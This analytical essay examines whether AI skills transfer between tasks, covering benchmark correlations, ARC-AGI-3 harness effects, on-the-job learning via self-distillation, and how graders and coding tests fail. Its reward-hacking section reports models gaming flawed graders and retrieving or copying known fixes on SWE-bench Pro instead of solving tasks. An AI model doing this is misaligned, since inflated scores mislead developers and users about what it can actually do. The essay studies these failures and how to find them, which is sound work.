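Other evidence seems much more favourable to the bet. Models that do well on one benchmark, or standard test, tend to do well on others. Epoch AI measured this with rank correlation, which is 1 when two benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The median correlation between pairs of benchmarks was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding tests, and still 0.68 for pairs in different categories. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) likewise found positive correlations between all 28 pairs of eight benchmarks.

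This makes it reasonable to sum up a model in one number, as Epoch AI does with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a principal component analysis of the data behind an earlier version of the index. The first principal component is the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible. In this analysis it accounted for about half, and every benchmark had a positive weight in it.

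Scores on different tasks can rise together from one model to the next even if improving a model at one task doesn't improve it at the others. Suppose a laboratory has separate teams working on spreadsheets and law, with separate training data and no transfer between the two. Its next four models score 20, 30, 40 and 50 on spreadsheets and 15, 25, 35 and 45 on law. The rank correlation is a perfect 1, but only because the laboratory funds both kinds of work each time.

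Something like this could be happening across the whole industry. Newer models are usually trained with more computing power and more data in every popular subject. Epoch AI warns that a benchmark with results for models from 2019 to 2025 will correlate with almost any other benchmark that covers a similar period. Correlations between models can't separate this general improvement from real transfer. Separating the two requires training on one subject and leaving the other out, as the experiments above did.

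Epoch AI calls the two possibilities the "deep" and "contingent" worlds. In the deep world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and developers can only raise or lower that ability. In the contingent world, models have many independent abilities, and developers work on all of them because customers want them.

The analysis also found a second, smaller pattern that gives some evidence for the contingent world. Models that scored high on it were good at operating software and relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics, and the top five were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on coding and on work that models do through software, and its models didn't become exceptional at mathematics as a side effect. The pattern was only borderline significant, so it doesn't rule out a large shared ability, but it suggests that a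 developer's training choices still affect which skills a model has.

A better test would be an unusual benchmark that no developer had trained for. If scores on it also followed the common factor, transfer would be a much more likely explanation. But Epoch AI points out that outsiders don't know what the models were trained on, so they can't tell which benchmarks would be unusual for those models.

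The common factor is still useful for forecasting. Whatever causes the correlation, a higher overall score is a good sign for skills that developers are already paying to improve, such as financial modelling. It's a less reliable guide to restaurant management, which few developers are working as hard to improve.

### A trained network and a learning algorithm

Arguments about transfer often confuse the generality of a learning algorithm with the generality of the networks it trains. Forethought illustrates the difference with board games. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind algorithm that improves by playing against itself, can master both chess and Go, but it trains a separate network for each. The network that has learned chess can't play Go, which has a different board, pieces and rules.

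The transfer ratio measures only the generality of the trained network. A ratio near 0 between chess and Go would not show that the algorithm was bad at learning Go. Judging the algorithm would require measuring its sample efficiency in each new game. Forethought relies on this distinction between network and algorithm when it argues that AI systems could develop a better learning algorithm using only digital tasks and then apply it to real jobs. It accepts that reinforcement learning seems to generalise only to a fairly limited extent so far, but expects the algorithm to carry over.

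A general algorithm can still require further training for each new skill. AlphaZero needed a full course of self-play for each game, and it could use the game's exact rules to simulate every move. A program has no such rules for working out how a restaurant's customers will react to a new menu.

The distinction is less clear for language models, because a trained model can still learn from what it reads in a session. If practice in many environments improves that ability, a transfer ratio based on first attempts at an unfamiliar job won't measure the improvement.

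## Can the system learn the skill on the job?

An AI system can learn a skill on the job, as a new employee does. With in-context learning, a model can use a fact after reading it once, but it loses what it learned when the session ends. Weight updates last longer but need far more data. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* presents this trade-off as a central problem for AI at work, because any one workplace produces little data and much of it isn't useful elsewhere.

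### What a session stores

While a model reads, it computes a set of numbers for every token and keeps them, so that it can refer back to them when it picks later tokens. Engineers call this store the key-value cache. Patel compares its size with that of the weights in Llama 3 70B, an open model with 70 billion weights:

- In a session, the cache grows by 320 kilobytes per token, or about 2.6 million bits.
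- Each weight takes up 16 bits, so the weights hold 1.12 trillion bits in all. Training used 15 trillion tokens, which works out at 0.075 bits per token.
- Dividing 2.6 million by 0.075 gives a ratio of about 35 million.

These figures are a good guide to memory use. The weights of this model take up 140 gigabytes, and a single user's session of about 430,000 tokens would take up another 140 gigabytes.

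But the ratio doesn't measure how well either method learns. Identifying one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes only about 17 bits, so nearly all of the 2.6 million bits store numbers the model calculated from the text and its own weights. The training figure is just storage space divided by the amount of text. If the developers had trained the same model on a tenth of the text, the training figure would be 0.75 bits per token and the ratio would fall to 3.5 million, although the training method would be no better. Comparing the two methods requires counting how many examples each needs to reach the same score on the same task.

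### Learning the rules of an unfamiliar game

ARC-AGI-3, a test from ARC Prize, measures learning within a session. Its 135 turn-based games come without instructions, so the player has to find out by trial what the controls do and what the goal is. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes a study of 458 people who tried the games, and people have solved all of them. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the score for each level is the number of actions a good human beginner needed, divided by the number the AI needed, and then squared. An AI that takes 40 actions where the person took 20 gets 25%. Using fewer actions than the person earns nothing extra. The score is therefore a rough measure of sample efficiency, or how much experience the AI needs to learn.

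When ARC Prize released the test in March 2026, the best model scored 0.37%, which ARC Prize revised to 0.50% in April. The models in ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* did no better. In July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%, and on 3 September ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for that model, 62.7% and 99.9%. These may no longer be the highest scores, because newer models have come out since, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon, which PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* mentions.

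Astra has two scores because ARC Prize ran it in two harnesses. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that a harness is the software around a model, which controls the tools it can use and what it remembers between requests. In the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra carries forward only the notes it selects. The other harness uses OpenAI's memory features, which keep the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and summarise old material when the conversation grows long.

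OpenAI had already tried these features on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) says that the official harness deleted the model's reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters.

| Model and games | Standard harness | With OpenAI's memory features |
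|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, semi-private games, low reasoning effort | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, semi-private games, high effort | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, semi-private games, maximum effort | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the memory features on, the amount of reasoning Astra did made almost no difference to its score. In the standard harness it mattered a lot, perhaps because the model spent much of its effort recovering conclusions it had already reached. But more reasoning didn't always help in that harness, where Astra scored 35.2% with reasoning effort set to none, twice its score at low effort.

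The gap between the harnesses implies that poor record-keeping, which is easy to fix, may make a system fail at a job it could have learned. The agent at the Stockholm café may be an example, since it seemed to forget old orders once they fell out of its context window. But memory features can't explain the whole rise in scores. Sol had much the same features and reached only 38.3%, so most of the improvement from Sol to Astra must come from the model.

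A harness can also contain a person's solution to the problem. The Decoder describes a test with Duke University in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-made harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder Chollet rules out harnesses built for the benchmark but accepts general settings that any customer can use. By that standard, the 99.9% is a fair measure of what Astra can do with its usual software, while the 62.7% is better for comparing it with other companies' models.

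It's harder to know whether developers trained their models on this kind of game. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. Opus 5 improved on its predecessor by much less on Witness, a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning, and did worse in a game that combined rules in an unusual way. Ning thinks this fits training on puzzle-game data, though his test can't show what data Anthropic used. If he is right, part of the rise on ARC-AGI-3 came from adding puzzle games as a separate skill. Astra also came out after the format was public, so the same doubt applies to its scores.

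Even so, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels when it used OpenAI's memory features. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their lead on this measure. So AI systems no longer always need more experience than people to learn something new, at least in games like these. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, and it notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the work in a restaurant.

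### Notes and very long sessions

The simplest way to save what a model learns in a session is to keep notes. Bedi (2026), in *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set*, reports that an agent running on GPT-5.6 won all 25 public games and wrote manuals. An agent running on Gemini 3.7 Flash then scored 96.42 using those manuals. This is a developer's report on his own product, and reading a manual for a game is much easier than working out its rules. Still, it shows that one model can pass on what it has learned to another without training.

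Notes can also preserve mistakes. Karten's *Continual Harness* describes an agent that rates its confidence in each note from 1 (an untested guess) to 5 (confirmed repeatedly). A café agent could mark "customers dislike rye bread" as a guess until a few more weeks of sales confirmed it.

Patel doubts that notes can build new skills. He imagines a saxophone student who tries the instrument once, writes down what went wrong and hands the notes to the next beginner. This is a good objection for skills that are hard to put into words, such as telling a macrophage from a dot that looks like one. It is weaker for facts like the café's missing stove, and a lot of what a new employee has to learn is facts of this kind.

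Some people think that very long sessions will make weight updates unnecessary. Patel describes their argument as follows. Employees are often said to need six months before they are worth their pay, and a model could keep six months of work in its context window. Whether that much work would fit depends on what the system records. Patel puts an hour of video at about 1 million tokens, so six months of 40-hour weeks would be about a billion. At Llama 3 70B's memory use per token, the cache would take up more than 300 terabytes. A written log of 5,000 tokens per working day would need only about 210 gigabytes, and more compact cache designs would reduce both figures.

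Such a log might well be enough for financial modelling, since most of what an analyst learns about a firm's house style comes from corrections that someone could write down. In a restaurant, it's harder to know in advance what to record.

Patel also argues that storing everything is a poor way to learn. He says that people compress their experience into intuitions, and that some people who can recall random tables of numbers years later struggle with abstraction. The comparison with human memory is suggestive at best, and the summaries that helped Sol already compress information within a session. His argument about waste is stronger. He estimates that 30–50% of a laboratory's computing power goes to serving users, and that the models learn almost nothing from this work, although it reveals the mistakes they make in real jobs.

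### Learning from feedback at work

In reply to an essay by Patel, Greenblatt argued that reinforcement learning could work much like human learning on the job. He thinks people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting what they do. Sometimes a colleague tells them, and sometimes they judge the result themselves. An AI could get reinforcement-learning updates from both kinds of feedback.

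Greenblatt accepted that this would currently work less well for AI systems than for people. AI systems learn less from each update and are worse at judging their own work, especially once training rewards them for a good verdict. He saw both as differences of degree that were already shrinking. When a commenter asked for evidence that reinforcement learning was becoming more sample-efficient, he said there wasn't great public evidence, but that AI companies had strong incentives to improve it and had probably made substantial gains. That is a reasonable guess, but we can't tell from it how large the gains are.

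He also expected AI systems to make up for some of this by sharing what they learn across many copies, as some products already do. Patel reports that Cursor Tab, which predicts programmers' next edits, learns from more than 400 million requests a day. But it learns the same thing from everyone, namely which suggestions people accept. A chain with thousands of cafés could use this approach to teach a shared model how rain affects bread sales, but it would be much less useful for teaching the model how one particular café works.

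### From the session into the weights

On-policy self-distillation is a way to make lessons from a session permanent without a grader or millions of users. Distillation means training one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs or token probabilities of another, the teacher. In self-distillation, both are the same model, but only the teacher has access to what happened in the session. "On-policy" means that the student is trained on text it generated itself.

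Suppose an agent has spent a week ordering bread for a café.

1. The training program sets up two versions of the model. The teacher has the record of the week in its context, and the student doesn't.
2. The student gets a prompt, such as a request to place Saturday's order, and writes an answer.
3. The program runs the teacher over the student's answer. At each point, it records the probability the teacher gives to each possible next token.
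4. The algorithm changes the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.
5. After many such prompts, the student should act as if it remembered the week, even without the record.

At the point where the student states the number of loaves, say it gives 20 a probability of 0.6, 35 a probability of 0.1 and all other numbers 0.3 between them. The teacher has seen the bread run out, so it gives 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. The usual measure of the gap is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

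**KL divergence = sum over the options of student's probability × ln(student's probability ÷ teacher's probability)**

Here the sum is 0.6 × ln 6 + 0.1 × ln(1/7) + 0.3 × ln 1.5, or about 1.0. It would be 0 if the two agreed. Training reduces it mainly by making 35 more likely and 20 less likely. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) started from this formula but found that weighting the sum by the teacher's probabilities worked better in practice.

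GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, but self-distillation corrects each token separately and needs only one attempt per prompt. Its main weakness is that the teacher has only the information it picked up in the session. If it has wrongly concluded that customers dislike rye bread, training will make the mistake permanent. Patel imagines a user giving the AI a thumbs up or down at the end of each week, and the AI being trained on that week only after a thumbs up. That would prevent training on a bad week, but probably wouldn't catch one wrong conclusion in a good week. He also notes that the teacher's corrections are less useful after the student makes an error, because the rest of the answer follows a path the teacher would never have taken.

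### How long the gains last

In the main experiments, the teacher works from tidier material than a week's record. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) explains that some methods show the teacher correct solutions or demonstrations, while another shows it feedback such as error messages.

Shenfeld and colleagues used expert demonstrations and a model with 7 billion weights. On a test of choosing the right software tool, the model solved 42% of problems unaided and all of them with a relevant demonstration in its context, so the model with a demonstration had a lot to teach the model without one. They then trained one model on three skills in turn: chemistry questions, tool use and medical reasoning. It kept each skill while learning the next, whereas with ordinary supervised fine-tuning, each skill declined once training moved to another.

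They also tested new facts, using Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025 that the model had never seen. After self-distillation, the model answered 89% of questions with every detail correct, compared with 80% after supervised fine-tuning on questions and answers, and 9% after further training on the articles alone. Without any of this training, the model scored 91% when given the right article in its context. Weight updates can therefore come close to in-context learning, but the researchers had to turn about 200,000 tokens of articles into a set of questions and answers about five times as large. Self-distillation also took about 2.5 times as much computation as supervised fine-tuning and four times as long.

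The method depends on how well the model learns in context. On the chemistry questions, it did worse than supervised fine-tuning with a model of 3 billion weights, but 7 points better with one of 14 billion. This is encouraging for the laboratories' much larger models.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Denser ≠ Better* that gains from the feedback-based method were much less durable. They trained a model on mathematics, science, tool use and coding, in that order. With the feedback-based method, the first stage raised the model's score on a competition mathematics test from 32.7% to 56.4%, compared with 44.7% for GRPO. By the end of the fourth stage, the score had fallen back to 34.4%, leaving less than a tenth of the gain. The model's tool-use score ended at 9.9%, down from 48.9% before any training. A version with a faster-changing teacher collapsed after the third stage and stayed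 near zero. The model trained with GRPO learned less at first but finished above its starting level in every category.

The two studies used different methods and tasks, so both results may be right. Demonstrations may be a steadier guide than feedback. Wang and colleagues also found that copying the teacher's reasoning as well as its answers helped with tool use, where the reasoning is short, but made results worse in mathematics and science, where it is long and full of false starts. This could be a problem for Patel's proposal, because a week of real work involves a lot of long reasoning.

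Neither study trained on more than four tasks in a row. A system that updated its weights every week would go through about 50 rounds of training a year. If each round preserved 99% of an earlier gain, about 60% of the gain would be left after 50 rounds, compared with about 8% if each round preserved 95%. An experiment with three or four rounds could easily miss that difference.

### Rehearsal in a home-made simulation

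A system might also get more out of scarce experience by practising in a simulation it has built from that experience. Patel calls this dreaming and considers it much more speculative than self-distillation. He cites the game-playing program EfficientZero as a precedent, and says it would probably beat a person if each had two hours with an Atari game they had never seen. EfficientZero plays dozens of simulated games for every step in the real game, so whether it learns from less experience than the person depends on whether simulated games count as experience.

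A future language model could do something similar on the job by building practice environments for the tasks a particular user gives it and updating its weights by training in them. Astra has already done part of this without updating its weights. When ARC Prize let it run code during the games, it wrote programs that modelled a maze and its moving guards, and checked the programs' predictions against what happened.

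Rehearsal gives a system more practice but no new facts about the world. This hardly matters for the mechanics of a financial model, because the spreadsheet program calculates the same results in practice as on the job. It matters a great deal in a restaurant. An agent that built its simulation from two weeks of sales during a heatwave could rehearse ten thousand evenings and still not discover, until the weather changed, that it had overestimated the usual demand for iced coffee.

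## Can the skill be practised and graded?

To train a skill, a developer must be able to recognise good attempts and collect many of them. A task that is easy to check can still be very hard to practise, and in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel argues that people underrate the need to collect many attempts.

Patel calls a task "grindable" if many copies of a model can attempt it in parallel from the same starting point. Coding usually qualifies, because a developer can give a thousand agents identical copies of a software project with one feature missing, then run the same tests on every result. Buying something from an online shop is just as easy to check, but a thousand agents can't practise the same checkout on Amazon, because the company would detect and block them. Barber and Denain note that Amazon has already blocked most AI agents from its site and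 sued the AI company Perplexity over a shopping tool.

Other skills are much harder to replay. Patel's examples are building a business, winning court cases, trading at a profit and helping a candidate win an election. People can recognise success in each, but it may take months or years to arrive, and nobody can rerun a campaign a thousand times with one speech changed to see whether the speech mattered. Trading is the weakest example, because a program can replay recorded prices any number of times, as long as the model's trades would have been too small to move them. However, the model may have learned in pretraining what happened next, and a strategy that suited an old market may fail in a new one.

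### Computer use as a test case

Patel's main evidence is that models improved more slowly at operating ordinary software than at mathematics and coding, although success is easy to check in all three. He says the slower progress is also likely due to models seeing much less good visual material than text in pretraining, and to video filling the context window quickly.

Developers can get around blocks like Amazon's by building clones of websites. Patel thought this took too much labour on a large scale, but expected computer use to improve a lot once AIs could build accurate clones themselves. XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) describes a benchmark that relies on such clones. It has 108 tasks, which take a person a median of about 1.6 hours, and 31 imitation websites, including email, banking and team chat. In one task, the agent has to file an expense claim using receipts from an email account,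 charges from a bank account and personal details from an old report. Partway through, a new email changes what the agent has to do. A simulated user answers the agent's questions.

The grader makes about 27 checks per task, which produce two scores. According to Epoch AI, full completion is the share of tasks in which every check passes, and partial credit is the average share of checks that pass. In the original tests, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest, with 20.6% full completion and 54.8% partial credit. Steel.dev, a website that tracks benchmark results, lists higher scores for later models, and Vellum, an AI software company, reports more figures from Anthropic.

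| System | Who ran the test | Full completion | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | The benchmark's authors | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Simular Sai | Simular, a co-author of the benchmark | 28.3% | 73.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Snorkel AI, another co-author | 31.4% | 68.3% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | 32.0% | 66.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI, on the tasks that work offline | not given | 72.6% |
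| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic, with modified tasks and grading | 39.6% | 75.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic, with modified tasks and grading | 41.7% | 77.9% |

The tasks and grading differ from row to row, so the table is only a rough ranking. Opus 5's completion rate was 8 points higher in Anthropic's run than in Snorkel's, so Anthropic's changes may account for much of Fable 5.1's lead over Muse Spark. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* compares its model only with Claude scores from the official settings, where Opus 5 gets 70.2% partial credit on the offline tasks. The newest models may do better, but Steel.dev has no entry for Claude Fable 5.2 or for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI launched on 17 November, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

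Excluding Anthropic's modified runs, full completion still rose from about 21% to 32% within months. On the first version of the benchmark, where a typical task takes a person about two minutes, Opus 4.8 had already reached 83.5%. Computer use no longer looks especially slow, although *OS-Omni Benchmarks AI Agents on Cross-Platform Long-Horizon Tasks* (Ellis, 2026) reports that agents still trail people by a significant margin on long tasks in a newer benchmark. The improvement fits Patel's prediction about clones, but the scores can't show whether practice in clones caused it.

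The agents' mistakes suggest that poor vision is not the main obstacle in long tasks. *OSWorld 2.0* found that agents handled clicking and coding well, but forgot constraints, missed messages that arrived mid-task, guessed when they should have asked, and skipped final checks. GPT-5.5 avoided much of the visual interface by doing 78% of its work through code, files and software interfaces. Vision has also improved quickly. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 92.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol 76.9% on ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can find the right control on a crowded screen.

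Patel's point about long contexts has more support. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20–24% of tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, but none that take more than 163 minutes. They failed more often because they lost track of what they had already read than because they ran out of steps. GPT-5.5 completed about as many tasks with 150 steps as with 500. An agent can practise keeping track of what it has read in a clone, where a program can send the same surprising email to a thousand copies of the model.

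Partial credit makes this practice more useful. Opus 4.8's scores imply that it passed about 43% of the checks in the tasks it didn't finish: (54.8 − 20.6) ÷ (100 − 20.6) = 0.43. An expense claim with 43% of the details right may be worthless to an employer, but the model can still learn from it.

### When the result takes six months

Suppose that six months of profit is the only reliable sign that an AI is running a restaurant well. Each round of training then requires running the restaurant for six months before updating the model, so a developer can complete four successive rounds in two years.

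A simulator allows far more practice. OpenAI estimates that Astra spends roughly 40 minutes on each task in the OSWorld 2.0 benchmark. At that speed, 1,000 copies running in parallel could make 36,000 attempts a day, in 36 successive rounds. Ignoring the time needed to update the model between rounds, that is more than 26,000 rounds in two years.

Running many real restaurants in parallel adds attempts but no extra rounds. A developer with 500 restaurants would get 2,000 results in two years and could still revise the model only four times. The extra results do help to separate good management from luck. Suppose a new ordering policy raises profit by 5%, while profits at otherwise similar restaurants vary with a standard deviation of 30%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the standard formula is:

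**Restaurants in each group = 15.7 × (standard deviation ÷ size of effect)²**

This gives 15.7 × (30 ÷ 5)², or about 565 restaurants with the policy and 565 without. Comparing each restaurant with its own past results would reduce the number, but only a large chain could run such a trial. The trial would also test just one policy, whereas a manager makes hundreds of decisions in six months.

Intermediate measures provide feedback sooner. Weekly figures for unsold bread, late deliveries and customers turned away would allow 104 rounds in two years and make it easier to tell which decision went wrong. But the AI may improve a measure in ways that harm the business, such as reducing waste by ordering almost no bread. A developer can score waste and shortages together, but it is harder to catch a policy such as cutting staff, which may raise profits for months before regular customers leave.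 The developer should therefore check periodically that restaurants with good weekly figures also make more money later.

Another option is to grade the model against past results. A program could show the model a café's sales up to a Friday, ask for Saturday's bread order and compare the answer with what the café sold that Saturday. It could repeat this for thousands of days across many cafés. On days when the bread ran out, however, sales may understate how much customers wanted. Sales records also can't show how customers would have responded to a different menu.

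Old records work better for financial modelling, because a company's results don't depend on a forecast that a model makes years later. A program can give the model a company's accounts for 2022, ask for a forecast of 2023 and score it against the actual results. Private accounts are safest, since the model may have read about well-known companies' results in pretraining.

To test an untried menu, the developer needs real or simulated customers. Even software is difficult to simulate. One researcher at an AI laboratory told Barber and Denain that people often use AI to write buggy copies of websites, producing many useless environments. Simulated diners are harder to check than a cloned website, which a developer can compare with the original. Someone would have to open a restaurant in a particular town to find out whether the simulated diners behave like the people there.

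### Four kinds of grader

Replaying an attempt helps only if something can score it. A developer has four main choices, and can combine them.

| Grader | Question about a financial model | Question about a restaurant | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact test | Does the balance sheet balance? | Did the order stay within budget? | Rejects good work in an unexpected form and ignores whatever nobody thought to test |
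| Model with a rubric | Does the analyst justify each assumption? | Can this kitchen cook every dish? | May misjudge, or reward work that only looks good |
| Expert judgement | Would a senior banker use it? | Would an experienced owner approve? | Slow and expensive, and experts disagree |
| Real outcome | Did the forecast come true? | Did the restaurant make money? | Arrives late and depends partly on luck |

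A rubric is a list of criteria, which lets a model score work that has no single right answer. OpenAI recently had about 100 ChatGPT users propose everyday tasks, such as planning meals or finding a flat, and write the rubrics for them. According to HeadTopics' *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra scores higher on new everyday task benchmark*, OpenAI required evidence that these users knew what a right answer looked like. For example, someone proposing a financial-planning task needed several years' experience working with a financial adviser. Once an expert has written a rubric, a model can apply it thousands of times, but results on such broad tasks can still be subjective, according to the article.

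Rubrics can also treat some mistakes as fatal. According to IBTimes UK, a model gets no marks on the main measure of the legal benchmark Harvey LAB-AA if its work contains a serious factual mistake, such as a made-up citation. A rubric for financial models needs a similar rule. Otherwise, a workbook could earn most of the points for clear labels and neat formatting even if it counted the company's debt as cash.

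Model judges need testing too. Before using a judge, *OSWorld 2.0* tested it on correct results and on wrong results that looked similar. The judges answer yes-or-no questions instead of giving an overall mark. They provide only 11.5% of the benchmark's total score, and never more than half of the score for any task.

In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave two AI judges, GPT-5.5 and a version of Claude Sonnet, 150 attempts that five benchmarks had marked as failures. The judges disagreed on 74 of them, either about whether the attempt had really failed or about the type of failure. They had nine types to choose from, so they probably agreed more often than that on whether an attempt had failed, but a training system that relied on their explanations would get conflicting ones about half the time.

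Two groups of people then reviewed all the disagreements and a sample of the agreements. In the final count, 15.3% of the original failure verdicts were wrong. In 10.7% the agent had succeeded but the benchmark's checker had rejected its work, and in another 4.7% the task was broken. The errors were spread very unevenly across benchmarks. Dong and colleagues found none in 24 attempts on WorkArena, which checks particular records in a business database, but five in 23 on WebArena, whose checks include matching the text of an answer. So good exact tests are possible when success leaves a definite record.

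Dong and colleagues looked only at failures, so they couldn't measure how often a checker passes bad work. In training, passing bad work may be a worse error than rejecting good work, especially while the model is weak. Suppose 4 of 64 attempts are good, and the grader passes 90% of good attempts and 5% of bad ones. On average it will pass 3.6 good attempts and 3 bad ones, so about 45% of the attempts that training rewards will be bad. If 32 of the 64 are good, only about 5% of the attempts the same grader passes will be bad. A grader that is accurate enough to test a strong model may therefore be too inaccurate to train a weak one.

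### Flawed tests in coding

Random grading errors tend to average out, because good attempts still pass more often than bad ones. An error in a test is worse, since it affects every attempt in the same way. Two OpenAI audits found that such errors are common even in coding, where automatic grading is relatively mature.

SWE-bench Verified gives a model a real problem report from an open-source software project and grades its fix with hidden tests. OpenAI created it in 2024 by having three experts check each of 1,699 problems and keeping the best 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second check of 138 problems that one of its models, o3, hadn't consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description of 82 of them (59.4%). The rate for the whole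 collection is probably lower, because OpenAI chose problems that were hard for models, but it is at least 16%, since those 82 are among the 500.

Overly strict tests affected 35.5% of the 138 problems. One test accepted only solutions containing a function called "get_annotation", a name the description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests covered work that the description left out. For example, the original programmer had fixed three bugs, but the description covered only one. A model that did exactly what the description asked would fail all 64 attempts at such a task and learn nothing from it.

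Worse, training could reward a model for remembering the original fix. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the reviewers considered almost impossible. In one, its written reasoning showed that it knew about a feature from the release notes for a later version of the software. That knowledge wouldn't help it fix a new bug.

OpenAI then recommended another collection, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew that advice a few months later. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, AI agents supervised by researchers judged 200 of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks to be broken, and software engineers judged 249 to be. Overall, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Some of the broken tasks had tests so incomplete that an unfinished solution could pass.

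Both collections took their tests from real projects, where programmers had written them to check one particular change rather than to accept every correct solution. Tasks written for training can avoid that problem, but careful review by experts doesn't catch everything. In financial modelling, too, a grader that compares each cell with a reference workbook will reject a correct model that puts depreciation on a different sheet.

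### Reward hacking

A flaw in a grader that lets bad work pass can lead to reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task as intended. Training makes the problem worse, because once a shortcut has earned the model a high score in a few attempts, the next update makes the model more likely to use it. People who build practice environments told Barber and Denain that resistance to reward hacking was their most important measure of quality, even though models had become less prone to it over the previous year. One founder said it takes "many many iterations" to check a grader for such weaknesses.

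The shortcut may lie in the environment instead of the grader. Coding agents can sometimes find the answer on the web or in later versions of the project's own files. Hyrax (2026) reports that Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, examined Claude Opus 4.8's successful attempts on SWE-bench Pro and found that 63% had retrieved the fix in one of these ways. When Cursor blocked both routes, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The model could evidently have solved most of those tasks without looking up the answer, but in training it would have practised searching for fixes more than working them out. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmark company Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings after finding that some models had copied solutions from project histories.

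Developers can search for loopholes before training starts. The *OSWorld 2.0* team used coding agents to attack its graders, then studied how leading models behaved in the tasks. The team describes a possible mistake in which a task asks for the shortest walking route but the grader checks only the places along the way, and so accepts a driving route. Such checks are worthwhile, but a model in training makes far more attempts than any team of reviewers and may find loopholes they missed. Anthropic seems to expect some faults to remain, since its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 mentions that the document setting out Claude's values has a passage permitting unintended strategies in buggy training environments.

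### Is checking easier than doing?

One reply to these problems is that checking work is usually easier than doing it, so capable AIs should be able to write good graders for skills they still lack. This is often true when the checker has information that the AI being tested doesn't. For example, a developer can break one formula in a correct financial model, ask the AI to find the fault, and grade its answer against the known change. Many questions about existing accounts also have exact answers. One task in the AA-AnalystAgent benchmark, which IBTimes UK describes, is to find how much California's Medicaid programme spent on medical transport.

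AIs are already helping to check graders. In the audit of SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI gave its agents access to the code so they could run tests and study failed attempts. The engineers agreed with 74% of the agents' classifications, and "not broken" was never their most common verdict on a flagged task. OpenAI says such checks were previously too expensive or impractical on a large scale.

But the agents were much worse than the engineers at noticing tests that covered too little, finding this flaw in 4.1% of the tasks while the engineers found it in 9.4%. This is a serious weakness for training, because such tests reward unfinished work. OSWorld 2.0 also used AI to write its first set of tests, but had two people complete every task and look for mistakes. For now, AI makes good graders cheaper to build, but human reviewers are still needed. Better models will probably narrow the gap, and the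 most convincing sign would be an AI-written grader whose scores still matched expert judgement after a long training run.

A skill is much harder to grade when judging the work requires the same knowledge as doing it. To decide whether a company's revenue is likely to grow by 8% a year, a checker needs to understand its market about as well as the analyst who made the forecast. An experienced restaurant owner can quickly reject a menu that the kitchen can't cook, and so could a model with a list of the equipment. Choosing the better of two workable menus is much harder, and may be no easier than writing one. A developer could still train an AI to order stock, plan rotas and compare suppliers, and let it test menu changes on a few real customers at a time.

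## What data and practice tasks are needed, and what they cost

A developer that knows how to grade a skill still needs something for the model to practise on. For the model to practise building a financial model, for example, the developer needs sets of accounts, a working spreadsheet program and a grader for each task. How much of this it has to buy depends on what its existing data lack. Forethought distinguishes shortages of quantity, quality and coverage.

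| Shortage | What the developer lacks | Financial modelling | Running a restaurant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | More data like the data it has | More forecasting tasks of the same difficulty | Sales records from more cafés |
| Quality | Better examples of a skill the data already show | Workbooks corrected by senior bankers instead of students' attempts | Orders and rotas from well-run restaurants instead of average ones |
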